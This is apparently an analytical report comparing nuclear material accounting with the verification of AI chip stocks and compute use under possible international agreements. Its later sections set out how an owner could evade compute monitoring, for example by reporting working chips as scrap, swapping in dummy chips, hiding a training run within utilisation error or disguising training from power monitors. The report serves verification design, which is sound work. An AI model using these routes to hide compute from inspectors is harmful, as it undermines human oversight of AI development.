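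However, the correction moved the gap to the laboratory. Suppose a laboratory records a shipment of 100 kg, but the conversion plant finds that only 90 kg arrived. The plant's balance is 10 kg short. If both sides correct the shipment to 90 kg, the plant's MUF becomes zero, but the laboratory has to account for the other 10 kg.

In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that the laboratory's balance for experiments in 1995–2000 contained MUF that measurement errors could not explain. Iran had stated in March that it had declared all its nuclear material and activities. The question was still open that November, according to the later of the agency's two reports, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). Inspectors had already found a 19.8 kg discrepancy at the laboratory in 2011, which later information from Iran only partly explained, according to Kuperman and colleagues.

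According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the agency then assessed that the laboratory had produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal, and that Iran had used some of it to make neutron sources for nuclear weapon development. The agency could not determine whether the metal was still missing, had been used up or was mixed with declared material.

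Ten kilograms of natural uranium is a thousandth of a significant quantity, so a test designed to detect the loss of a full significant quantity would miss it. The discrepancy mattered because it was evidence of undeclared work. Inspectors found it about two decades after the experiments by comparing their own measurements with Iran's declarations, as they do when they calculate D.

More recently, the IAEA has lacked the reports it needs to check the material balance at some Iranian facilities. In November 2025, it reminded Iran of its obligation to report on the affected facilities and the material in them (IAEA, 2026).

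### How operators and inspectors follow up a significant MUF

The easiest step is to check the records for copying mistakes, missing transfers and unrecorded decay. At Tokai, this kind of check accounted for 29 kg without any new measurements.

Staff can also take stock again. In February 2025, MUF at Urenco's Capenhurst site in England exceeded the action level, the size of difference that calls for an investigation. Urenco planned an extra stocktaking while the plant was out of operation. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) watched the work, interviewed the staff responsible and gave the stocktaking a green rating, according to ONR's *Capenhurst Works UUK* (2026).

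A second stocktaking may find a can that staff missed or counted twice, but it does little to reduce measurement error in the year's receipts and shipments. At the reference plant, random error in the closing inventory accounts for only 0.25 kg² of the 13.67 kg² variance of MUF. Measuring that inventory again would therefore leave about 98% of the variance unchanged.

If the difference remains, staff can recalibrate instruments and remeasure items with a more accurate method, and the regulator can check whether σMUF is right. ONR's *Springfields Works* (2026) describes a November 2025 inspection of a British nuclear fuel site, intended to compare the operator's σMUF with ONR's own calculation.

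Opening and cleaning the equipment is the most direct way to find hold-up, but it stops production and can require new glove boxes. Operators therefore have reason to argue for trying less intrusive measurements first, as PNC did. At Westinghouse's uranium plant in Columbia, described earlier, better statistical analysis of the existing measurements was enough.

After investigators find the cause, the operator corrects the records and the state sends revised reports to the IAEA. Each correction needs its own evidence, or it is no better than the unverified "MUF tuners" described earlier.

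### Why some differences are never resolved

Some differences become too small to investigate with the available measurements. If the comparison at Tokai had a standard deviation of 1% of throughput, or about 66 kg, the remaining 59 kg would not be statistically significant. That difference could include a real loss of 8 kg without looking unusual.

The evidence can also disappear. By the time Japan's working group finished, some of Tokai's waste was already in glass. In Iran, the experiments were more than twenty years old, and undeclared metal would have been difficult to identify once mixed with declared material.

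In other cases the operator or the state does not give inspectors the access or information they need. The IAEA can ask for a clean-out or a corrected report, but PNC resisted a clean-out for some time, and Iran's first corrected report did not resolve the agency's question. Inspectors then have to keep asking or treat the unresolved difference as a possible violation. Lyman criticises the IAEA for being reluctant to do the latter.

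Investigators also have to judge when to close a case. All three corrections at Tokai made the apparent loss smaller. Investigators looking for reasons why material only seems to be missing may stop once the remaining loss looks acceptable, and they have less reason to look for errors whose correction would increase it. The remainder they accept is therefore a biased estimate of the amount still missing, even if every correction is sound.

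### Published figures

Japan's government has reported the country's plutonium stocks every year since 1994. Cabinet Office, MEXT and METI's *我が国のプルトニウム管理状況* (2006) presents this as a way to make plutonium use more transparent. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, has published versions that include the MUF for each type of plant. CNIC's *Data* explains that some imbalance is inevitable at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium, but is a particular concern when the error is large enough to be significant.

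The 2007 table from CNIC shows that Rokkasho separated 1,880 kg of plutonium during its test operation and had a MUF of −1.3 kg. The table uses a minus sign for a decrease in stock, so this is an apparent loss, which the IAEA would write as +1.3 kg. With the reference plant's errors, σMUF for that throughput would be about 7 kg. A plant that had lost 8 kg would report an apparent loss of 1.3 kg or less about one time in six. The comparison is rough, because the table covers only the part of the plant from separation to storage.

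In Britain, an audit published in February 2005 gave a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. Lyman attributes it to the Sellafield site, and Kuperman and colleagues to the site's mixed oxide fuel plant. BNFL said that the figure did not mean that anyone had removed material. This may well have been true, but MUF alone was not enough to establish it. ONR now publishes a yearly overview of British safeguards, most recently the *Safeguards annual report 2025*, and summaries of individual inspections.

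The operator of Dounreay, a former reprocessing site in Scotland, had likewise said that its discrepancies came from the accounting process and not from lost material. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers dismantling an old fuel plant there found 2.29 kg of highly enriched uranium, some of it trapped in ventilation ducts and equipment. The uranium had never left the site, but the operator had not known where it was until the dismantling.

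## What would an error budget for counting AI chips look like?

If a country opened its chip records to inspectors, measurement error would be close to zero, because AI chips are individual items with serial numbers. The remaining errors would come from incomplete records, dummy or relabelled chips, and conversions between chip types. An outsider who has to estimate production from company revenue would face a much larger error, and could miss the loss of almost half the stock.

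### A balance for a million chips

For a country or a company over one period, the balance has the same form as for plutonium:

chip MUF = (opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported − chips retired) − closing stock

Suppose a country starts with no AI chips and receives a million in a year, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 10,000. The 10,000 is an assumption, because chips have no agreed significant quantity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls AI development "large-scale" if it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, so a figure of this size is reasonable.

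With a 5% false alarm probability and a 95% detection probability, σ can be at most 10,000/3.29 = 3,040 chips, or 0.3% of the million.

| How well inspectors know the million | σ (chips) | Smallest loss detected 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ledger entry in 1,000 is wrong, independently | 32 | 104 |
| One entry in 1,000 is wrong, all in the same direction | 1,000 | 3,290 |
| Inspectors know receipts only to 5% | 50,000 | 164,500 |

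In the first row, clerks are as likely to enter a chip twice as to leave one out, so the thousand mistakes mostly cancel. In the second, a software fault affects every delivery in the same way. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, found such a fault in its own count in April 2026. It had failed to subtract one company's chips from a remainder category, which inflated its total by about 5%. On a million chips, that would be an error of 50,000.

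A fixed loss also becomes harder to find as the stock grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. A σ of 3,040 is 0.02% of that stock, the same percentage as the target for systematic error in weighing a can of plutonium oxide.

### Estimating production from outside

Manufacturers rarely publish chip counts. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI estimates them by splitting the reported revenue among chip models and dividing each model's share by its estimated price. The errors are mostly systematic, since a wrong price affects every chip of that model sold in the quarter.

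Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. A 90% interval extends 1.645σ to each side, so its full width is 3.29σ. That is also the smallest loss that a balance detects 95% of the time, so the width of a published interval gives the detectable loss. When the interval spans a factor of two, about half the stock would have to be missing for the balance to detect the loss that reliably.

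Companies have occasionally disclosed totals that can be compared with Epoch AI's estimates. The last column below shows the MUF an inspector would have calculated using Epoch AI's estimate as the book figure and the company's total as the count.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Apparent MUF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +300,000 |
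| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −460,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2, first estimate | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +1,100,000 |

None of these differences is evidence of missing chips. The two Nvidia errors partly cancel, leaving the combined estimate only 2% too low. One possible reason is that Epoch AI assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, the newer generation. That kind of mistake has little effect on a count of all chips, but it distorts an estimate of computing power because a Blackwell chip is more powerful than a Hopper chip.

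The company figures need interpretation too. Nvidia's chief executive spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip), but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Amazon wrote that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running.

Outsiders know least about Chinese production. Epoch AI collected estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend chips that range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China.

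Access to factory records would remove most of this error. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But if 100,000 of the million chips came from other makers, and inspectors knew that number only to within 20%, σ would still be 20,000 and the smallest detectable loss about 66,000.

### Smuggled chips

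Chips smuggled out of a country appear as a loss in its balance if someone counts the chips that remain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 466,000 AI chips into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The 90% interval is 211,000 to 1,086,000. The estimate is 660,000 H100e when measured in computing power, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

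The number of chips bought legally is known much more precisely than the number smuggled. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's purchases from foreign suppliers at over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 395,000 to 570,000. That interval is 175,000 H100e wide, compared with 1.3 million for smuggled chips.

Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total in two ways, much as a shipper and a receiver each measure the same delivery. Adding up alleged diversions from indictments and press reports, and allowing for undetected cases, gave a median of 530,000 H100e. Multiplying the number of sellers in China by their likely sales gave 700,000. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that has been detected, and it introduces a systematic error. Epoch AI puts this share between 10% and 80%, so the same evidence could imply totals that differ by a factor of eight.

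Other published estimates are similar, but they share some evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips reached China in 2024. ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate started from that figure, and Epoch AI's model of sellers uses parts of CNAS's work. One of CNAS's sources was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where 132 listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". If the shared evidence is wrong, all three estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

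The closest real example of a chip MUF is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000, more than a third of the imports. Measurement error cannot explain it, but the chips could have been in transit, in storage or resold legally, and nobody has proved the allegation of smuggling.

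Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers costing $35,000 to $49,000 per chip, it would represent 65,000 to 91,000 chips. Customs values can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

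### Broken chips and chips in transit

Retirements are the chip equivalent of measured waste. Epoch AI assumes a chip lasts three to six years. If a stock of a million chips stayed the same size, its owners would therefore retire 167,000 to 333,000 a year. An owner could hide 10,000 working chips by reporting them as scrap.

Published failure rates give little help in judging whether a reported number of scrapped chips is plausible. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs in which failures came 56.6 hours apart on average at the peak. At that rate, there would be about 155 failures a year, or 5% of the GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many failures needed repair by the vendor. These rates cover different equipment and different kinds of fault, and neither measures how many chips the owners threw away.

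The timing of individual failures is largely random. Among a million chips with a 5% annual failure rate, the number of failures would vary by only about 220 from chance alone. Uncertainty about the rate is systematic and far larger. An inspector who assumed 5% when the true rate was 6% would underestimate failures by 10,000 chips, which is as large as the loss the inspection is meant to detect. Inspectors should therefore record the serial number of each scrapped chip and watch its destruction instead of calculating retirements from a failure rate.

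Repairs and spares create similar gaps. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of data from Delta, a large AI system, to project that bigger systems would need 5–20% more equipment than their workload requires to cope with failures. For a million working chips, that means 50,000 to 200,000 spares, some of which could be on a shelf or at a repair shop during a count.

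New chips also spend time in transit. If the million arrive evenly over a year and each takes two weeks to get from factory to data centre, about 38,000 are on the way at any moment. The error from missing a shipment usually reverses in the next balance, as it did with the can that staff missed at the plutonium workshop. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. If the number in transit also grows, the next balance reverses the old error but adds a larger one.

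Here is a budget for the million chips. The percentages are illustrative, and the errors are assumed to be independent of each other.

| Source of error | Assumption | Kind of error | σ (chips) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong ledger entries | 1 in 1,000 | Random | 32 |
| Fault in the ledger software | 0.1% of 1,000,000 | Systematic | 1,000 |
| Scrap records | 2% of 50,000 | Systematic | 1,000 |
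| Unrecorded chips in transit | 5% of 38,000 | Systematic, reverses in the next balance | 1,900 |
| Total with complete factory records | | | 2,400 |
| Makers outside the records | 20% of 100,000 | Systematic | 20,000 |
| Total with incomplete factory records | | | 20,100 |

With complete factory records, the smallest detectable loss is about 7,800 chips, which meets the requirement. With incomplete records it is about 66,000, and better bookkeeping in the data centres would barely reduce it.

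### Dummy chips and random checks

The budget does not cover deliberate falsification. As with fuel assemblies, an owner could swap a chip for a dummy without changing the count, so inspectors have to test whether chips are genuine, though they do not have to test many.

If a million chips include 10,000 dummies, inspectors need to check only about 300 chips for a 95% chance of picking at least one dummy, according to the sampling formula used earlier for false plutonium batches. If their test recognises a dummy only half the time, they need to check about 600 for the same chance of recognising one.

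Ordinary ledger mistakes mean that inspectors need a larger sample. If one entry in a thousand is wrong for innocent reasons, a sample of 300 will contain at least one wrong entry 26% of the time. Inspectors could check 630 chips and raise an alarm only if they find three or more discrepancies. This would keep the probability of a false alarm below 3% and still detect 10,000 missing or false chips 95% of the time.

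Inspectors should not choose serial numbers from the owner's ledger, because they would never ask about a chip that the owner left out. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction and verifying each chip's owner and location. An inspector could then pick a serial number from the factory's records and ask the current owner to produce that chip. Chips that report their own location could make these checks cheaper, although anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

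Baker and colleagues also suggest that users of small quantities might be exempt. If the limit were 100 chips, a hundred front companies could collect 10,000 chips without an inspection. Small purchases play a part in smuggling, and C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, identifies direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutes as one of three likely routes. But two large cases account for more than 80% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, though small cases may be harder to detect, so their true share could be larger.

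### Converting between chip types

A count treats an old chip and a new one as equal. To compare them, Epoch AI divides each chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which gives its value in H100 equivalents (H100e). A loss of 10,000 H100e could be about 4,300 of Google's TPUv7 chips, which are rated at 2.3 H100e each, or 67,000 of the H20s that Nvidia designed for China.

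The conversion to H100e depends on what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought almost 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e, or about 0.15 each. Yet it considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for running finished models, rather than training them. If one H20 were worth one H100 for that work, the same chips would count as almost 1.5 million H100e. An error in a conversion factor is systematic because it applies to every chip of that type.

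Uncertainty about the mix of chip types adds to this. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes a larger share were Blackwells.

Inspectors can avoid most of these problems by keeping a separate balance for each chip type and converting only when they need a total. A relabelled chip would then appear as a loss in one balance and a gain in another.

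### Counting chips by their electricity

If inspectors cannot enter a data centre, they might estimate how many chips it holds from its power use. Epoch AI describes Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in the world and, in a September 2026 estimate, puts its capacity at about 946 MW. A 5% error in that figure would be about 47 MW.

The number of chips that represents depends on the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives OpenAI's disclosed power capacity and an estimate of its computing capacity. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

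| End of year | Power | Estimated capacity | Power per H100e | H100e on 47 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 1.9 kW | 24,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 1.6 kW | 30,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million H100e | 1.1 kW | 42,000 |

With the 2025 factor, the site would hold about 846,000 H100e, and the smallest loss that a power estimate with a 5% error could detect 95% of the time would be 139,000 H100e. Detecting a loss of 10,000 H100e would require a power error of no more than 3.4 MW, or 0.36%.

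An electricity meter might achieve that, but the conversion factor would not. An inspector who used the 2024 factor would calculate 609,000 H100e for the same site, 237,000 fewer. The factors are also not independent measurements, because Epoch AI calculates OpenAI's computing capacity from the disclosed power and assumptions about the chips (*AI Chip Users Documentation*).

An analyst can estimate the number of physical chips in a data centre from its power draw and the maximum power of one chip. According to Epoch AI, a whole data centre draws roughly twice the combined maximum of its chips. At that ratio, 47 MW would correspond to about 34,000 H100s, rated at 0.7 kW each, or about 20,000 chips rated at 1.2 kW. An inspector therefore has to know which chips are inside to estimate their number from power.

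If the million chips were divided equally among ten sites, independent errors of 5% at each would give a total σ of about 15,800 chips. A 5% error in a conversion factor shared by all the sites would give 50,000. Power measurements also miss chips that are switched off, including any in a warehouse. They are more useful for finding undeclared sites. An agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to halt the development of superintelligence would combine satellite and power analysis with supplier audits, inspections and whistleblowers to find such sites.

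### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is the most detailed early comparison. Its author, Mauricio Baker, who also led the 2025 report on verification, argued that nuclear inspectors had already managed challenges as difficult as those of an AI treaty. Inspectors in both fields have to check national inventories of items with civilian uses, protect secrets and anticipate well-resourced cheats. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be below or close to what states accept for nuclear non-proliferation.

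The conclusion depends on states first having secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owners' data, and a limited verification system that they could expand quickly. Baker notes that states may be less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear safeguards, because AI security has been a lower priority.

His review also found that the strongest nuclear systems had no known major failures, but that an earlier IAEA system, designed mainly for declared sites, repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. A chip balance has the same weakness. If a factory's output is never recorded and its chips run in a secret data centre, the chips are missing from both sides of the balance, so chip MUF is zero.

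Baker and colleagues start from an IAEA framework and treat hidden data centres separately from unaccounted use of known ones. They expect a cheat to choose the route least likely to be detected, but warn that small violations on several routes can add up. An owner who wanted 10,000 chips could report 4,000 working chips as scrap, buy 3,000 through exempt companies and leave 3,000 out of the stock records, and each amount could pass its own test. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also concludes that no single method is foolproof and recommends combining several.

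The comparison is too pessimistic about measurement, because chips are more like a reactor's fuel assemblies than the dissolved plutonium at a reprocessing plant.

The comparison is too optimistic about timing. A state needs at least a week to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, but a stolen server is ready to use once it has power, cooling and a network. Inspectors can look for the equipment that provides these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips stacked on a table are visibly not in operation.

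The number of chips that counts as a significant quantity would also change over time, whereas 8 kg of plutonium remains equally useful to a weapon maker. Baker and colleagues avoid defining large-scale computing by today's leading chips because a future consumer product may match them. If one new chip could do the work of two old ones, a threshold of 10,000 old chips would become 5,000 new ones, and the permitted σ would fall from 3,040 to 1,520.

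There appear to be no published target values for chip counts. Epoch AI's intervals describe how well outsiders can estimate sales, not the accuracy an owner or inspector should achieve. A useful set of targets would cover the share of ledger entries that are wrong, the delay in recording shipments, and the chance that a test recognises a dummy, and would split each into random and systematic parts. The nuclear targets are based on decades of paired measurements by operators and inspectors, but chip inspectors would have to start with prospective values.

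## What would an error budget for measuring the use of computing power look like?

Shared errors would dominate the budget, as they do at a large reprocessing plant. To detect an undeclared training run that uses 1% of a big cluster's yearly computing, inspectors would need a total error of about 0.3%. The usual estimates are off by several per cent to a factor of two. Inspectors would probably do better to assign every hour of chip time to a declared job and check a sample of those hours.

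The operations that chips carry out are a bulk quantity, unlike the chips themselves, which are items. Nobody can count 10²⁷ operations one by one, so the total is always an estimate, and an owner can divert some operations to hidden work without removing any chips.

### A balance with no stock

The balance for a cluster has only two terms:

compute MUF = operations the chips performed − operations in declared jobs

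A chip cannot save unused operations for later, so the error budget has no terms for opening inventory, closing inventory or hold-up. It includes only the error in throughput, which grows with the size of the plant.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simpler version called compute accounting. Operators compare their total declared and verified use with the total computing their chips could have done, to show that too little computing is left over for a violation.

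Suppose a cluster performs 10²⁷ FLOP a year, about what 80,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would do at 40% of their peak speed. Its theoretical capacity is 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so 1.5 × 10²⁷ goes unused even if nobody hides anything. That is enough for 150 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the hidden run in this example. Inspectors therefore have to find out what the chips actually did, in addition to their capacity.

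The EU's AI Act provides a legal reason to use 10²⁵ FLOP as the significant quantity. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities", and places extra duties on its provider (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The example cluster could do that much work in under four days, and 800 of its chips could do it in a year.

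### Two estimates and their errors

The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The other estimate starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text that the model trains on. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from it.

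| Factor | Size of the error | Shared across the year? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | Near zero with complete records | Yes, if a ledger is wrong |
| Time | About 1% if nobody subtracts outages | Partly |
| Peak speed | A factor of two for the wrong number format | Yes, for every job in that format |
| Utilisation | Typically 20–60%, so a guess can be far off | Yes, for similar jobs |
| Parameters | Near zero for the developer, but large if the count includes inactive ones | Yes, for each model |
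| Training tokens | Small in the developer's own records | For each run |
| The factor of 6 | About 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, for similar models |
| Repeated operations | Up to half as much again | Yes, for similar jobs |

The last row refers to operations that chips repeat to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run that its operator declares as 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. In a balance, the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would look like undeclared use.

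Erben and colleagues calculated the 6% for Llama by comparing the simple formula, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They consider the difference small, and it is small for judging one model, but the gap of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a quarter of the hidden run.

Comparing the two estimates for the same model is like comparing an operator's measurement with an inspector's. Across 23 models, a regression found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, with an uncertainty of 0.68. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a provider broke the rules. A false estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP would pass that test even if the honest estimate were 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

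### The European margin

The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* allow providers to use either method, or another one, as long as the error is, "in the providers' best judgement", no more than 30% of the figure they report. Providers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

One of the Commission's examples shows how easily an estimate can miss this margin. An image model took 200,000 hours of chip time, on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates about 10²³ FLOP. If utilisation were 20%, the total would be 4.3 × 10²² FLOP.

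The 30% margin has a different purpose from an international target value. An analyst can put a target value's random and systematic parts into an error budget, whereas the margin is a tolerance for one model's total that isn't split this way and has no stated probability. Estimates that are off by 5% and by 29% both satisfy it. The margin also rests on the provider's judgement instead of paired measurements. Neither the margin nor the target values are binding, although according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

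Within the 30% margin, a provider could report 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that used 10²⁵. The margin is far too wide for a cluster balance. If 30% is a 95% interval, one standard deviation is about 15%, and an error of that size shared by all the declared jobs would hide the loss of up to half the cluster's work.

The reports would not add up to the chips' total work anyway. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the provider discards, but leaves out model evaluations, failed experiments and repeated operations. A balance built from these reports would show a large apparent loss even at an honest company. Inspectors would need a separate declaration of everything the chips did.

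### What outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute for individual models and labels each estimate by its accuracy. According to its *Changelog*, the labels have referred to 90% confidence intervals since June 2024.

| Label | Accurate to within | Interval for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | A factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
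| Speculative | A factor of 30 | 3.3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ |

Even with the best label, an estimate must reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before a reader can be about 95% sure that the model passed the European threshold. These intervals apply only to models that Epoch AI knows about, so they can't help find a secret run.

### Skimming 1% of a cluster

With a 5% false alarm probability, detecting 10²⁵ FLOP out of 10²⁷ with 95% probability requires a σ of 10²⁵/3.29, or 0.3% of the total.

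Suppose inspectors know the declared jobs exactly but know utilisation only to within 5%, with the same error all year. This is optimistic, given how widely utilisation varies. Then σ is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the size of the hidden run. An annual balance has a 7% chance of detecting the run, compared with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is hidden. The chance of detection is the same whether the operator finishes the run in a week or spreads it over the year. The smallest amount that the balance would detect 95% of the time is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 16 such runs.

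Monthly balances help only if the operator is in a hurry:

| Duration of the hidden run | Share of the cluster's work in that time | Detection by annual balance | Detection by monthly balances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 months | 4% | 7% | 20% |
| 1 month | 12% | 7% | 77% |

Here the inspector can test twelve times without raising the threshold, because all twelve balances contain the same error and their false alarms occur together. But the operator can choose the top row, so the guaranteed chance of detection is still 7%, as the earlier result on frequent balances predicts. However, Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months, so a model that takes a year may be out of date when it is finished.

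An inspector could also compare each month with the ones before, as SITMUF does. This would reveal a run that began in June, but not one already under way in January. Utilisation changes with the mix of jobs, so a jump in June could have an innocent cause.

### Separate meters

Dividing the cluster among several separately calibrated meters would make the shared error average out. If the declared jobs are known exactly, 11 meters accurate to 1% or 271 meters accurate to 5% would be enough. But if half the variance of the 1% meters came from a reference instrument they all shared, the total error would never fall below 0.7%, however many meters were used.

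The declared side of the balance has errors too. The illustrative budget below covers the whole calculation, assuming independent errors and the right number format. The last column also assumes 25 separately calibrated meters accurate to 1% and a detailed record of the operations in every job.

| Source of error | Quick estimate | Metered cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips in use | 0.1% | 0.01% |
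| Running time | 1% | 0.05% |
| Speed achieved | 5% | 0.2% |
| Operations in declared jobs | 6% | 0.2% |
| Total | 7.9% | 0.29% |
| Smallest hidden use detected 95% of the time | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The metered cluster just meets the standard. It is not clear that anyone could build it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes meters inside the chip that would record clock cycles or similar signs of activity and sign each reading cryptographically. The signature would prove which chip produced the reading, but the reading would still be wrong if the meter were badly calibrated. Erben and colleagues also point out that current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for two processes on the same chip, as an inspector would need to if hidden work ran beside declared work.

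Power meters outside the chip are harder to tamper with, but they measure energy, and the conversion to operations is very uncertain. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips. Even in a single number format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, mainly with the values that the chip was multiplying. Across formats it varied by a factor of about 25. Idle power ranged from 63 to 96 watts. The operator controls all of this, so the verifier has to allow for the most expensive honest explanation:

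hidden operations ≤ (spread in energy for the declared work + spread in idle energy) / energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the upper bound on hidden work is 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in its declared format. The bound can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. It is deliberately cautious, since it takes the extreme of every range at once, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hides at least 0.41 times that capacity. If the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same observed conditions and impose further restrictions, the bound falls to 0.059 times capacity. For the example cluster, that would still be about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 hidden runs.

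The calculation already assumes a perfect power meter, so installing more of them or calibrating them better would not lower these figures.

### Treating jobs as items

Inspectors can avoid the conversion, and the need to know utilisation, by counting chip-hours instead of operations. The example cluster has about 700 million chip-hours a year, and the hidden run uses 7 million of them. If the operator has to assign every chip-hour to a declared job, inspectors can pick some at random and check whether the chips were doing the declared jobs. As with dummy chips, if 1% of chip-hours are falsely declared, a sample of about 300 is enough.

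The method then depends on how well a test can detect hidden work in one chip-hour. One possible test re-runs part of the declared job. Another records how the chip behaves during permitted work and looks for departures from that pattern. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the second approach with a current probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. The probe recorded the chip while it was idle and while it ran a small language model, and an algorithm learned the pattern of these permitted recordings without being given any recordings of training. It then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, some only about five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds.

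There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. On 80,000 chips, that rate would produce about 9,000 false alarms an hour. A sample of 300 chip-hours would contain about 34 false alarms and about three chip-hours of real hidden training, so inspectors would need a second test to tell the false alarms from the hidden training. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm.

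The reference recordings are a calibration, and a bad calibration causes a shared error here too. When the recordings left out a permitted activity altogether, the monitor usually gave constant alarms, which made the mistake obvious. But the monitor missed hidden training, without any sign of a problem, when the recordings themselves contained some training. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip does while they record the reference.

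Monitoring that relies on the chip's own logs seems easier to evade. Kimpson reports that a classifier by Rahman and Tajdari, which used such logs from nine types of chip, was 98% accurate in ordinary conditions but detected only 43% of one kind of disguised training.

A meter on the whole building is less intrusive than a probe on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the building's power draw a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise they tried hid training in most five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs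 over a day.

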